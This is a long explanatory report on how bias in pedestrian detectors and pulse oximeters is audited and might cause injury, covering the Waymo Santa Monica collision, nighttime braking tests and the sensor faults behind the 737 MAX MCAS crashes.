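A separate miss rate for each group is useful only if the test includes enough people from that group. A detector that finds all 20 wheelchair users in a test could still have a true miss rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Measuring a miss rate of 30% to within 3 percentage points takes about 900 people. To find 900 children in data where children make up 2% of the people, annotators would have to label about 45,000 people.

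### Audits by age, gender and skin tone

Brandão took published results for 33 detection methods and labelled the people in the INRIA test photographs by age and gender. He used only people who were near the camera and mostly unobstructed, to separate the effect of age from that of small size. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all 24 of the best. The average difference was about 4 percentage points, or 7 points among the best 24. Women were missed slightly more often than men, but the difference was not statistically significant.

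This evidence is weaker than 27 out of 33 makes it look. Of the 589 labelled people in the set, 7%, or about 41, were children, so a difference of 4 percentage points amounts to fewer than two children. All the methods were tested on the same children, so a few awkward photographs could have counted against most of the methods at once. Brandão also did all the labelling himself, and the photographs show urban scenes but not driving situations.

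Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, worked on a larger scale, with eight detectors and 8,311 street images from four datasets. Four of the detectors find objects of all kinds and four only pedestrians. All are research models, which may differ from the ones carmakers install. Two annotators labelled age and gender independently, with a third person to settle disagreements. Skin-tone labels came from a single American dataset, because the European images showed very few dark-skinned people. The current version of the study gives these average miss rates:

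| Group | People labelled | All images | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 2,724 | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 789 | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The gap for children, 20.14 points, is by far the largest. It appeared in all eight detectors and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. More accurate detectors did not remove it. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a rate about five times as high. PRNet, the worst, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. Cascade R-CNN is still much safer for children, so the ratio between the two miss rates is a poor guide on its own to which detector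 to use.

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to small size, since children and undetected people both tended to have small bounding boxes. Their study probably understates the gap at equal distances, because it included only people at least 50 pixels tall in the image. With the camera described earlier, that means adults up to 34 metres away but small children only up to 22 metres away.

At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, six of them by a statistically significant margin, while by day there was almost no difference. The study does not establish a cause. The gap for children also grew at night, from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points, but that increase could be due to chance. Judging from the percentages, the night images contained only 71 children, so the uncertainty for a single detector is about 11 points either way. There is much stronger evidence that darkness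 makes detectors miss more people of every group.

These miss rates are for single images, and a moving car takes many. If misses in successive images were independent, a detector that misses 24% of adults and 44% of children in each image would miss 0.08% of adults and 1.6% of children in five images in a row. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 1.5, but children would be about 20 times as likely as adults to go undetected, compared with less than twice as likely in a single image. But successive images look much alike, so a detector that misses a child once will often miss her again. Finding out whether such gaps have injured anyone requires accident records.

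### The revised skin-tone result

The first version of this study made headlines by reporting that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, by 7.52 percentage points. Later versions report that detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 0.44 points. The current version does not mention the earlier figure or explain the change where it reports the skin-tone result.

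The two versions' figures for images taken without rain show where the change came from. The last row of the table averages the six detectors other than YOLOX and RetinaNet.

| Detector | First version: light-skinned, dark-skinned | Later version: light-skinned, dark-skinned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOX | 6.5%, 33.7% | 4.2%, 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8%, 33.2% | 6.6%, 3.8% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2%, 33.5% | 32.2%, 33.3% |

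Nearly all of the skin-tone gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, and it disappeared when their results changed. Their miss rates for adults in the same images also fell, from 28.3% to 10.5% for YOLOX and from 22.3% to 12.5% for RetinaNet. New skin-tone labels could not have lowered these rates, and different images would have changed the other six detectors' results too. The researchers most likely corrected something in how they ran these two models or processed their output.

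The average difference in the current version is small, but results varied between detectors. Five of the eight missed light-skinned people more often, by up to 3.9 points, and three missed dark-skinned people more often, by up to 3.4. The study therefore no longer supports a general claim that pedestrian detectors miss dark-skinned people more often, although a particular model may. An earlier study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found lower precision for darker-skinned people, but it tested only two general object detectors on one dataset.

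A distribution shift seems to have affected people in the American images regardless of skin tone. By day, the four pedestrian-specific detectors missed 37 to 56% of the light-skinned people in those images, but only 25 to 34% of men across all four datasets. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of three of these detectors trained on CityPersons, a collection of German street scenes. If Li and colleagues used similar versions, the unfamiliar streets would explain much of the difference.

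### Reweighting and training for the worst-off group

The simplest remedy is to give smaller groups more weight in the average. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026), a study of software that estimates where a person is looking, describes three common ways to do this. Oversampling duplicates images of the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. Resampling draws images from small groups more often. Loss reweighting leaves the data unchanged but multiplies each error by a weight inversely proportional to the size of the person's group.

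If the two groups in the first example have equal weight, the average rises from (10 + 30)/2 = 20% before the change to (9 + 60)/2 = 34.5% after it, so training would now reject the change. Equal weighting requires each child, including any who is mislabelled, to count 49 times as much as each adult. If the network has already memorised the few children in its data, the training error for both groups is near zero, and reweighting has little error left to correct.

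In a related field, *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026), a paper on software that recognises faked videos, reports that balancing the data by gender brought only limited improvement when researchers used it alone.

A stricter method ignores the average and minimises the error of whichever group is worst off:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

In practice, the training program raises the weight of the group with the highest error after each round and lowers the other groups' weights. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) lists this minimax approach as an established way to reweight a dataset. The approach would rule out the harmful change in the first example, because that change raises the worst group's miss rate from 30% to 60%.

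The minimax rule can also favor a change that causes far more misses than it prevents. Suppose children are hard to detect mainly because they cover few pixels, and a change lowers their miss rate from 30% to 29% but raises that of adults from 10% to 20%. The rule favors this change, even though the detector would find 2 more children and miss 980 more adults among the same 10,000 people. Developers who use the rule therefore need to limit how much the miss rates of other groups may rise. They usually also need group labels for the training images, although the survey describes one method that needs only a small labelled set.

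### Collecting and generating more data

Adding images of the people a detector misses would directly address their scarcity in the training data. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) presents a collection built for this purpose, with separate categories for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The labels also let developers calculate a miss rate for each category. Brandão warns that such data can be hard to collect because street images that clearly show age and gender raise privacy problems, and some countries may restrict photographing children.

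Synthetic images avoid those obstacles, but how developers combine them with real ones seems to matter a good deal. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* warns that detectors can rely on traces left by the image generator, so that gains in fairness do not carry over to real footage. For example, if most of the children in a training set are synthetic, a detector could learn to treat the generator's texture as a sign of a child.

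*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) reports that training on balanced, purely synthetic images reduced gender and skin-tone bias more than existing methods did, but did not eliminate it. Mixing real and synthetic images introduced new spurious correlations.

Training on synthetic images first and real ones second may work better than mixing them. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) trained a disease classifier on synthetic scans, then fine-tuned it on a small set of real ones at a tenth of the learning rate. For the worst-off demographic subgroup, this scored 0.367 higher than mixing the two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That gain is large, but its size may not carry over to pedestrian detection, because medical scans are much more uniform than images of a street at dusk.

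Li and colleagues propose brightening dark street images and raising their contrast, because detectors did better by day, with smaller detection gaps for women and children. That evidence comes from different photographs taken by day and by night, not from the same photographs before and after editing. Brightening an image also can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues took a small version of YOLOv12, a general object detector, and trained it further on CityPersons, a pedestrian dataset. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between people with legs together and legs apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, and the gap between straight and bent elbows fell from 7.7 to 4.3. But the detector's extra misses on side views, compared with back views, rose from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

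## Has algorithmic bias in a deployed system injured or killed anyone?

At least one death, that of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, fits the statistical sense of bias. The evidence is much weaker that bias against a group of people, such as children, has injured or killed anyone. The audits that found children harder to detect tested research models on single photographs, whereas a car on the road tracks objects over many images and often has radar or lidar too. A difference in detection between groups may therefore disappear before it affects braking.

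### From a missed image to a missed person

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 30% of images, and a car takes ten images as it approaches one (invented figures). If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in all ten is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

That is about six in a million. If the misses share a cause, such as a coat whose outline the detector doesn't recognise, the detector misses the same 30% of pedestrians in every image, and the chance is 30%.

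Real detectors probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a detector might always miss 1 pedestrian in 10 because of how they look, and miss the rest at random in 22% of images. Its single-image miss rate would also be 30%, but it would miss 10% of pedestrians in all ten images. An audit of single images can't distinguish these three detectors, although the risk of missing a pedestrian in all ten images differs by a factor of up to 50,000.

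A second sensor helps if it isn't vulnerable to whatever made the first one fail. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. But a child half hidden by a parked car is a small target for both lidar and cameras.

Late detection can injure people too. Suppose a tracker accepts an object after three detections, and the camera takes ten images a second. With the average miss rates that Li and colleagues measured, 23.8% for adults and 43.9% for children, the tracker needs 3.9 images on average for an adult and 5.3 for a child, even if all misses are independent. The child costs the car an extra 0.14 seconds. A car that travels at speed v, brakes with deceleration a and starts braking t seconds too late to stop in time hits the pedestrian at:

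√(2 × a × v × t)

If a car travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) and braking at 0.9 g would stop just short of an adult, it would hit a child at about 12 mph if it started braking 0.14 seconds later for the child. Whether any real car behaves this way depends on its tracker, its other sensors and how often it misses a pedestrian throughout an approach, which the audits did not measure.

### The Santa Monica collision

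At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from a school camera and the car. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane, then crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped in front. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in clear daylight. It braked and hit her near its front-right headlight.

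The NTSB's account gives neither the time of detection nor the impact speed, so both are known only from Waymo. *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California* reports the company's claim that its system detected the girl as soon as she came into view from behind a vehicle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo puts the impact speed at under 6 mph. Waymo also cites its own peer-reviewed model, which estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

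By a rough calculation, a car braking at 0.9 g needs about 0.6 seconds and 9 feet (2.9 metres) to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A driver who had slowed only to 14 mph by the same point would have begun braking about a quarter of a second later. By the same calculation, the robotaxi would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had begun braking a tenth of a second earlier. A detection delay of one or two images could therefore have decided whether it hit her.

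Nothing published so far points to bias. The Suburban, at about 1.9 metres tall, would have hidden most adults too. Investigators could test for bias by replaying the recorded scene with a simulated adult in the girl's place and comparing the detection times. NHTSA is instead investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to speed limits and how it responded after the impact (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

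Those are questions about planning, and a lower speed alone could have prevented the collision. It happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, where the limit rises to 25 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 15 mph that braked at the same spot and equally hard would have stopped just short of the girl. Waymo's comparison with a human driver doesn't settle this if the modelled driver was also going 17 mph, because a careful driver might have passed a queue of parents' cars more slowly.

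Federal agencies are also examining how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports that in Austin, Texas, the cars repeatedly drove past or failed to stop fully for buses loading or unloading students. This too may be a fault in how the software applies traffic rules rather than in how well it detects children.

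### Waymo's pedestrian-injury figures

If robotaxis often failed to detect one group of pedestrians, their injury record might show it. Waymo reports on its safety website that its cars were in 5 crashes that injured a pedestrian over 170.7 million miles without a human driver, up to December 2025. It calculates that average human drivers would have had 66 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, so its figure is 92% lower. Quartz (2026) reports a 93% reduction for the period up to March 2026, which includes the Santa Monica collision.

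Waymo takes its own crash count from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human figure from police records. It raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 45 crashes and the reduction would still be 89%. Chance matters more than the correction because there were so few crashes. Even if the corrected benchmark is exact, 5 crashes are compatible with a true reduction of about 82% to 98%.

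The method has passed peer review, but the company did the analysis itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did a more limited independent analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher than theirs in Austin. The 68% figure covers crashes of all kinds, not pedestrian injuries specifically.

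Waymo breaks its figures down by city, severity and type of crash, but not by the age or skin tone of the people hit. With only 5 crashes, such a breakdown would show little anyway. If children normally made up 10% of injured pedestrians (an invented figure), the chance of finding at least one child among 5 victims would be 41%. If the cars doubled the risk to children relative to adults, the chance would be 63%, so a single injured child would be consistent with either case.

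A large overall reduction can also coexist with bias. Suppose human drivers would have injured 60 adults and 6 children, and robotaxis injure 3 adults and 2 children. The robotaxis have cut injuries to adults by 95% but to children by only 67%. Children are still much safer than with human drivers, but one or both of the injured children might have escaped injury if the software detected children as well as it detects adults.

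### Tests of production cars

Closed-track tests avoid the problem of having few accidents to study, and they test the whole system from sensor to brakes. The best-known American tests use both child and adult dummies but change other conditions as well. The American Automobile Association's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) describes a test in which a child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, while an adult dummy simply crossed the road. ITS International's *Most pedestrian detection systems ‘hit pedestrians at 30mph’* (2019) reports that cars travelling at 20 mph hit the child dummy 89% of the time. The parked cars may explain much of that rate.

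The rating test has a similar limitation. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the child dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, while the adult dummy crosses in the dark. A manufacturer can therefore learn from the test whether its car brakes for a child, but not whether it would brake sooner for an adult in the same place.

Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested the effect of clothing more directly in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three 2023 SUVs at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. People quickly recognise the moving strips as a walking person. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention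 sensors* (2025), shows each car's average speed reduction with low-beam headlights.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
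| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Across all conditions, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. These are not estimates of how often the cars would hit people on the road, because the researchers chose difficult conditions and ran at most three trials of each. But the zero speed reductions for reflective strips are probably not due to chance. With 20 lux of street lighting, the level US authorities recommend for crosswalks, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black and did not slow at all for the same dummy with strips.

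Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered the strips as separate objects instead of one person. They could not inspect the systems' internals, and they leave open whether the hardware or the algorithms were at fault. The failure was sensor degradation if a bright reflection overwhelmed the camera, but algorithmic bias in the statistical sense if the camera recorded the dummy clearly and the detector had been trained on too few images of people in reflective clothing.

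The standard IIHS night test may have contributed. Its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned its second-highest rating, "advanced". Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to design for a narrow range of appearances.

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow material rather than black. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested four newer cars' response to such clothing at night, also at 25 mph, with low beams and no street lighting. Each car made five runs per outfit.

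| Car | Avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing | Avoided it in high-visibility clothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The totals, 12 and 13 of 20, obscure a difference in the Honda Accord's results. It neither warned nor braked in any of the five runs with high-visibility clothing, but responded in three of five with ordinary clothing. That difference alone could be due to chance, but the Honda CR-V also failed to respond to reflective clothing in every trial. By day, the Accord avoided the dummy every time in both outfits, so neither the fabric's colour nor its shape can fully explain the failures.

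These results also suggest that misses are not independent from one image to the next. The Camry warned about two seconds before it would have reached the dummy, so at ten images a second the dummy was detectable in at least 20 images. A detector that missed it at random in 30% of those images would still have found it about 14 times. Five runs without any response from the Accord therefore suggest a cause that lasted for the whole approach, either in the detector or in a later check that kept rejecting its detections.

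Road workers and emergency crews are most clearly at risk, since they wear reflective clothing beside moving traffic at night. In both studies, however, the cars hit only dummies. A real crash would also involve a driver, who is responsible for braking and can probably see reflective clothing well. An investigator would need both the car's perception log and a record of what the victim was wearing to attribute an injury to this weakness.

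### Pulse oximeters

The best-documented case of a biased device in everyday use comes from medicine. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining red and infrared light through it. Blood with little oxygen absorbs more red light. Each heartbeat briefly adds arterial blood to the finger, so the device can separate the pulsing part of each signal (AC) from the steady part (DC) and compute a ratio:

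R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

A calibration curve converts R into oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Manufacturers fit this curve to measurements on volunteers, which makes it a very small learned model. A common textbook approximation is:

saturation (%) = 110 − 25 × R

Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs red light more strongly than infrared. Dividing each signal by its steady part should cancel this difference, because melanin dims both parts of a signal equally. But some error remains, possibly because the light sources emit a range of wavelengths and melanin changes the mix that reaches the blood. On the approximate curve, an R that is 0.12 too low makes the reading 3 percentage points too high. If few of the volunteers have dark skin, the calibration won't correct for this error.

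*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured directly in arterial blood. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of readings for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In a second group, from intensive care units at many hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used recorded race as a stand-in for skin colour, which makes the comparison less precise but is unlikely to create a gap this large.

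*Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19* (Fawzy and colleagues, 2022) estimated that wrong pulse oximeter readings led clinicians to recognise eligibility for treatment at a 29% lower rate for Black patients than for White patients, and at a 23% lower rate for Hispanic patients. Wong and colleagues (2021) found that patients with low oxygen that the oximeter missed died in hospital more often than other patients. Sicker patients may be more likely to have low oxygen that the oximeter misses, so that study doesn't establish how many deaths the wrong readings caused.

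The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect the accuracy of pulse oximeters. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance that recommends testing new pulse oximeters for medical use on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones. Its 2013 guidance had recommended testing on at least 10 people, including two with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. FDA guidance is not legally binding.

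A pulse oximeter is not an autonomous system, because a nurse or doctor decides how to respond to its reading. But some ventilators act on the reading without a command for each change. Hamilton Medical's IntelliVent-ASV and SLE's OxyGenie, which is designed for newborn babies, both adjust the oxygen supply to keep the measured saturation within a target range. If the reading is 3 points too high, a controller that holds it at 94% keeps the patient's actual saturation at 91%. It will keep the patient there for hours, because the reading stays within the target range. A blood test would reveal the error if someone ordered one.

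The three studies cover oximeter readings in ordinary care and do not report harm through an automated controller. Such harm is plausible because the controller uses the same kind of reading, but it remains an inference.

### Attributing a single injury

Even with good data, bias is easier to establish for a group than for one patient. If Black patients at the Michigan hospital had had the same rate of hidden low oxygen as White patients, about 69% of their cases would not have occurred:

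(11.7 − 3.6) / 11.7 ≈ 0.69

A patient's chart does not show whether her case belongs to the 69% or to the rest. Researchers have established that the bias exists in devices in use, and they have good evidence that it delays treatment. They can also strongly infer that it has contributed to deaths, though nobody can identify the victims.

The same calculation for children hit by automated cars would require knowing how often deployed vehicles fail to brake in time for a child and how often they fail to do so for an adult in the same situation. The age gap in research detectors' performance makes injury through bias plausible, but its frequency can't be estimated without those rates. An automated car injured a child in the Santa Monica collision, but showing that it would not have injured an adult would require the detection log, which neither the NTSB nor NHTSA has published in its account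 of the case.

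## How does a faulty sensor lead automation to a fatal action?

A broken sensor can cause automation to act on a false reading, as a biased pulse oximeter can with a ventilator, but the error can be much larger and can begin within a second. The best evidence comes from aviation, because flight recorders store both sensor readings and the software's response. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after a single sensor on each aircraft gave a false reading.

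### Types of sensor fault

Let x be the true value, y the value the sensor reports and t the time since the fault began.

| Fault | Output | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuck value | y = c, whatever x is | XL Airways 888T (2008) |
| Constant offset | y = x + b | Lion Air 610 (2018), with b of about 21° |
| Drift | y = x + r × t | A gauge that slowly loses its calibration |
| Spike | y = x, apart from brief jumps | Qantas 72 (2008) |
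| Loss of signal | No value, or one marked invalid | An earlier sensor on the same Lion Air aircraft |

Loss of signal is the easiest of these faults to handle, because the software can stop using the sensor and alert someone. Two simple tests can screen out some false values. A range test rejects physically impossible readings, and a rate test rejects readings that change faster than the real quantity can. A moderate offset or a slow drift passes both tests, and the software then acts on the false value.

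The Lion Air aircraft had a silent fault and then a plausible false reading within three days, both involving the left angle-of-attack sensor. This small vane near the nose turns with the airflow and measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, traced the sensor's history in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

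On several flights from 26 October 2018, the sensor's signal dropped out because of a break in its wiring. The computers marked the data as invalid, and warning flags replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar fitted a second-hand replacement that read about 21° too high, and the computers accepted its data as valid. The KNKT concluded that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated this sensor a year earlier.

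A test after installation should have revealed the error. Denpasar didn't have the recommended test equipment, so the engineer used an alternative method of moving the vane fully up, to the centre and fully down, and checking the angle shown at each position. The engineer did not record those angles. The engineer later gave investigators photographs as evidence of the test, but they showed a different aircraft.

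### How MCAS used the reading

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the 737 MAX's flight control computers. At a high angle of attack, it tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing added it to make the control column heavier to pull as the angle of attack rises. The original version worked as follows:

- It ran only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.
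- It used one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. The left computer, which reads the left sensor, was in charge after power-up, and the two computers then alternated from flight to flight.
- When the reading exceeded a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser in the nose-down direction for up to about 10 seconds.
- A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

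Restarting made sense if a persistently high reading meant that the aircraft was still close to a stall, but the constant 21° offset kept the reading high even in level flight, so MCAS kept restarting. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it. On other 737s, doing so blocks nose-down trim, but Boeing had set this protection to switch off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was designed to work against a pilot pulling the nose up.

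The aircraft had the information needed to detect the fault, since the right-hand sensor was working. Boeing had intended an alert to appear whenever the two sensors differed by 10° or more for 10 seconds. However, a software error made the alert depend on an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought and only about 20% of airlines had. Boeing found the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

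### Lion Air 610

On the evening of 28 October, another Lion Air crew flew the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the false reading. They stopped the repeated nose-down movements by switching off the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, then moved the stabiliser with a hand wheel. In their maintenance report, they wrote that speed and altitude readings disagreed, but did not mention using the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Engineers in Jakarta cleaned a connector, flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft for its next flight.

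MCAS used the left sensor again the next morning, probably because someone had switched off the aircraft's power overnight. If the power had stayed on, the right-hand computer, which had a working sensor, should have been in control.

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. on 29 October with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. The computers also use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so those readings were wrong on the captain's side. The crew therefore faced several alerts, none of which identified the sensor.

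When the flaps first reached the up position, the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about 10 seconds, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for almost three minutes, and then retracted them. Over the next five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, about once every 16 seconds, and the crew trimmed it back up each time. During much of this, the first officer was looking for and reading the unreliable airspeed checklist. At 6:30:48, the captain asked him to take over.

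| Time | Trim input | Stabiliser position afterwards (units) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6:30:49 | First officer, nose up, 3 seconds | 5.4 |
| 6:31:00 | Automatic, nose down, 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 6:31:08 | First officer, nose up, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 6:31:15 | MCAS, nose down, 3 seconds, then first officer, nose up, 1 second | 2.9 |
| 6:31:19 | First officer, nose up, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS, nose down, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
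| 6:31:36 | First officer, nose up, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 6:31:43 | MCAS, nose down, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

From 6:31:00, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds in these four activations, while the first officer trimmed it up for only 8. He was pulling on the control column with up to 93 pounds (42 kg) of force. He trimmed the nose up once more and MCAS activated a final time before the recording ended at 6:31:54, and everyone on board died.

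The previous crew had survived the same fault, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. They had recognised it as a stabiliser problem, whereas the crew of flight 610 were working through an airspeed checklist. Neither the flight manual nor their training mentioned MCAS, and KNKT judged its design and certification inadequate.

### Ethiopian 302

In November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told 737 MAX pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser kept moving nose-down without a command. The Ethiopian Airlines crew that took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 did so but could not save the aircraft. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

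Both angle-of-attack sensors gave normal readings until just after lift-off. The left reading then rose to 35.7° and jumped to 74.5° in three-quarters of a second, while the right one never exceeded 15.3°. An airliner cannot climb at an angle of attack of 74.5° or change its angle by almost 39° in under a second. A check on either the reading's range or its rate of change could have rejected it, but the computers used it. One of them calculated a minimum speed above the aircraft's maximum permitted speed without raising an alert.

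The autopilot was the first system to lower the nose, trying to gain speed because the false reading made the aircraft appear too slow. It disconnected after 32 seconds. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in 9 seconds. The captain trimmed up for about 2 seconds, which brought the stabiliser only to 2.3 units. MCAS then activated again, and the captain reversed the movement with a longer input.

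The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. The next MCAS command had no effect, but the stabiliser remained at 2.3 units, far from its position before MCAS first activated. Both pilots had to pull hard to hold the nose up. The first officer tried to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel and said it did not work.

Speed made the problem worse. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and airspeed had risen from 267 to 332 knots in the 38 seconds between the first MCAS activation and the cutout. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed, so the same stabiliser position produced forces about 55% stronger:

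(332 / 267)² ≈ 1.55

More than two and a half minutes later, the stabiliser moved again in response to electric trim, which implies that the crew had switched its motor back on. They trimmed the nose up only briefly. Five seconds after their last input, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1 unit. The aircraft went into a dive steeper than 40° and hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

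### Where the investigators disagreed

The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB agree that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian finding that these nose-down inputs were the probable cause of the crash. The investigators disagree about why the sensor failed and how much the crew's actions contributed.

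The Ethiopian bureau wrote that the false reading occurred because electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production made the sensor's heater fail. The NTSB found that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had hit the vane and broken it off. The NTSB says it gave the Ethiopian bureau evidence for this during the investigation.

The flight data fit the NTSB's explanation better. The heater keeps ice off the vane, and an iced vane would normally stick rather than jump by almost 39° in under a second. The anti-ice warning light also came on four seconds after the two sensors' readings began to diverge. An impact that tore off the vane could explain both the jump and the later warning, although the order alone isn't conclusive because a warning light may lag.

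In its comments of December 2022, the NTSB also argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. The French investigation bureau, BEA, took a similar view in *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023), accepting the role of MCAS but calling for more analysis of the crew's performance. The high thrust and brief trim inputs support that criticism. But the crew had to manage thrust and trim with the stick shaker running and false speeds on the captain's display, both caused by the same faulty sensor.

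Whether a bird strike or an electrical fault disabled the sensor, the requirement for MCAS is the same. Designers have to expect such failures sooner or later, and the software must not endanger the aircraft when one happens.

### Redundancy and voting

The standard protection against a faulty sensor is redundancy, which means measuring the same quantity with several sensors. With two sensors, software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is right. With three, it can take a majority vote or use the middle value.

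Suppose each sensor has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of failing on a given flight. A two-out-of-three vote fails if at least two sensors fail. If the faults are independent, the probability is:

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

That is about 3 in 100 million flights. But some events, such as a software error or icing, can disable all the sensors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a share β of each sensor's faults is of this kind, the probability becomes approximately:

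βp + 3 × ((1 − β) × p)²

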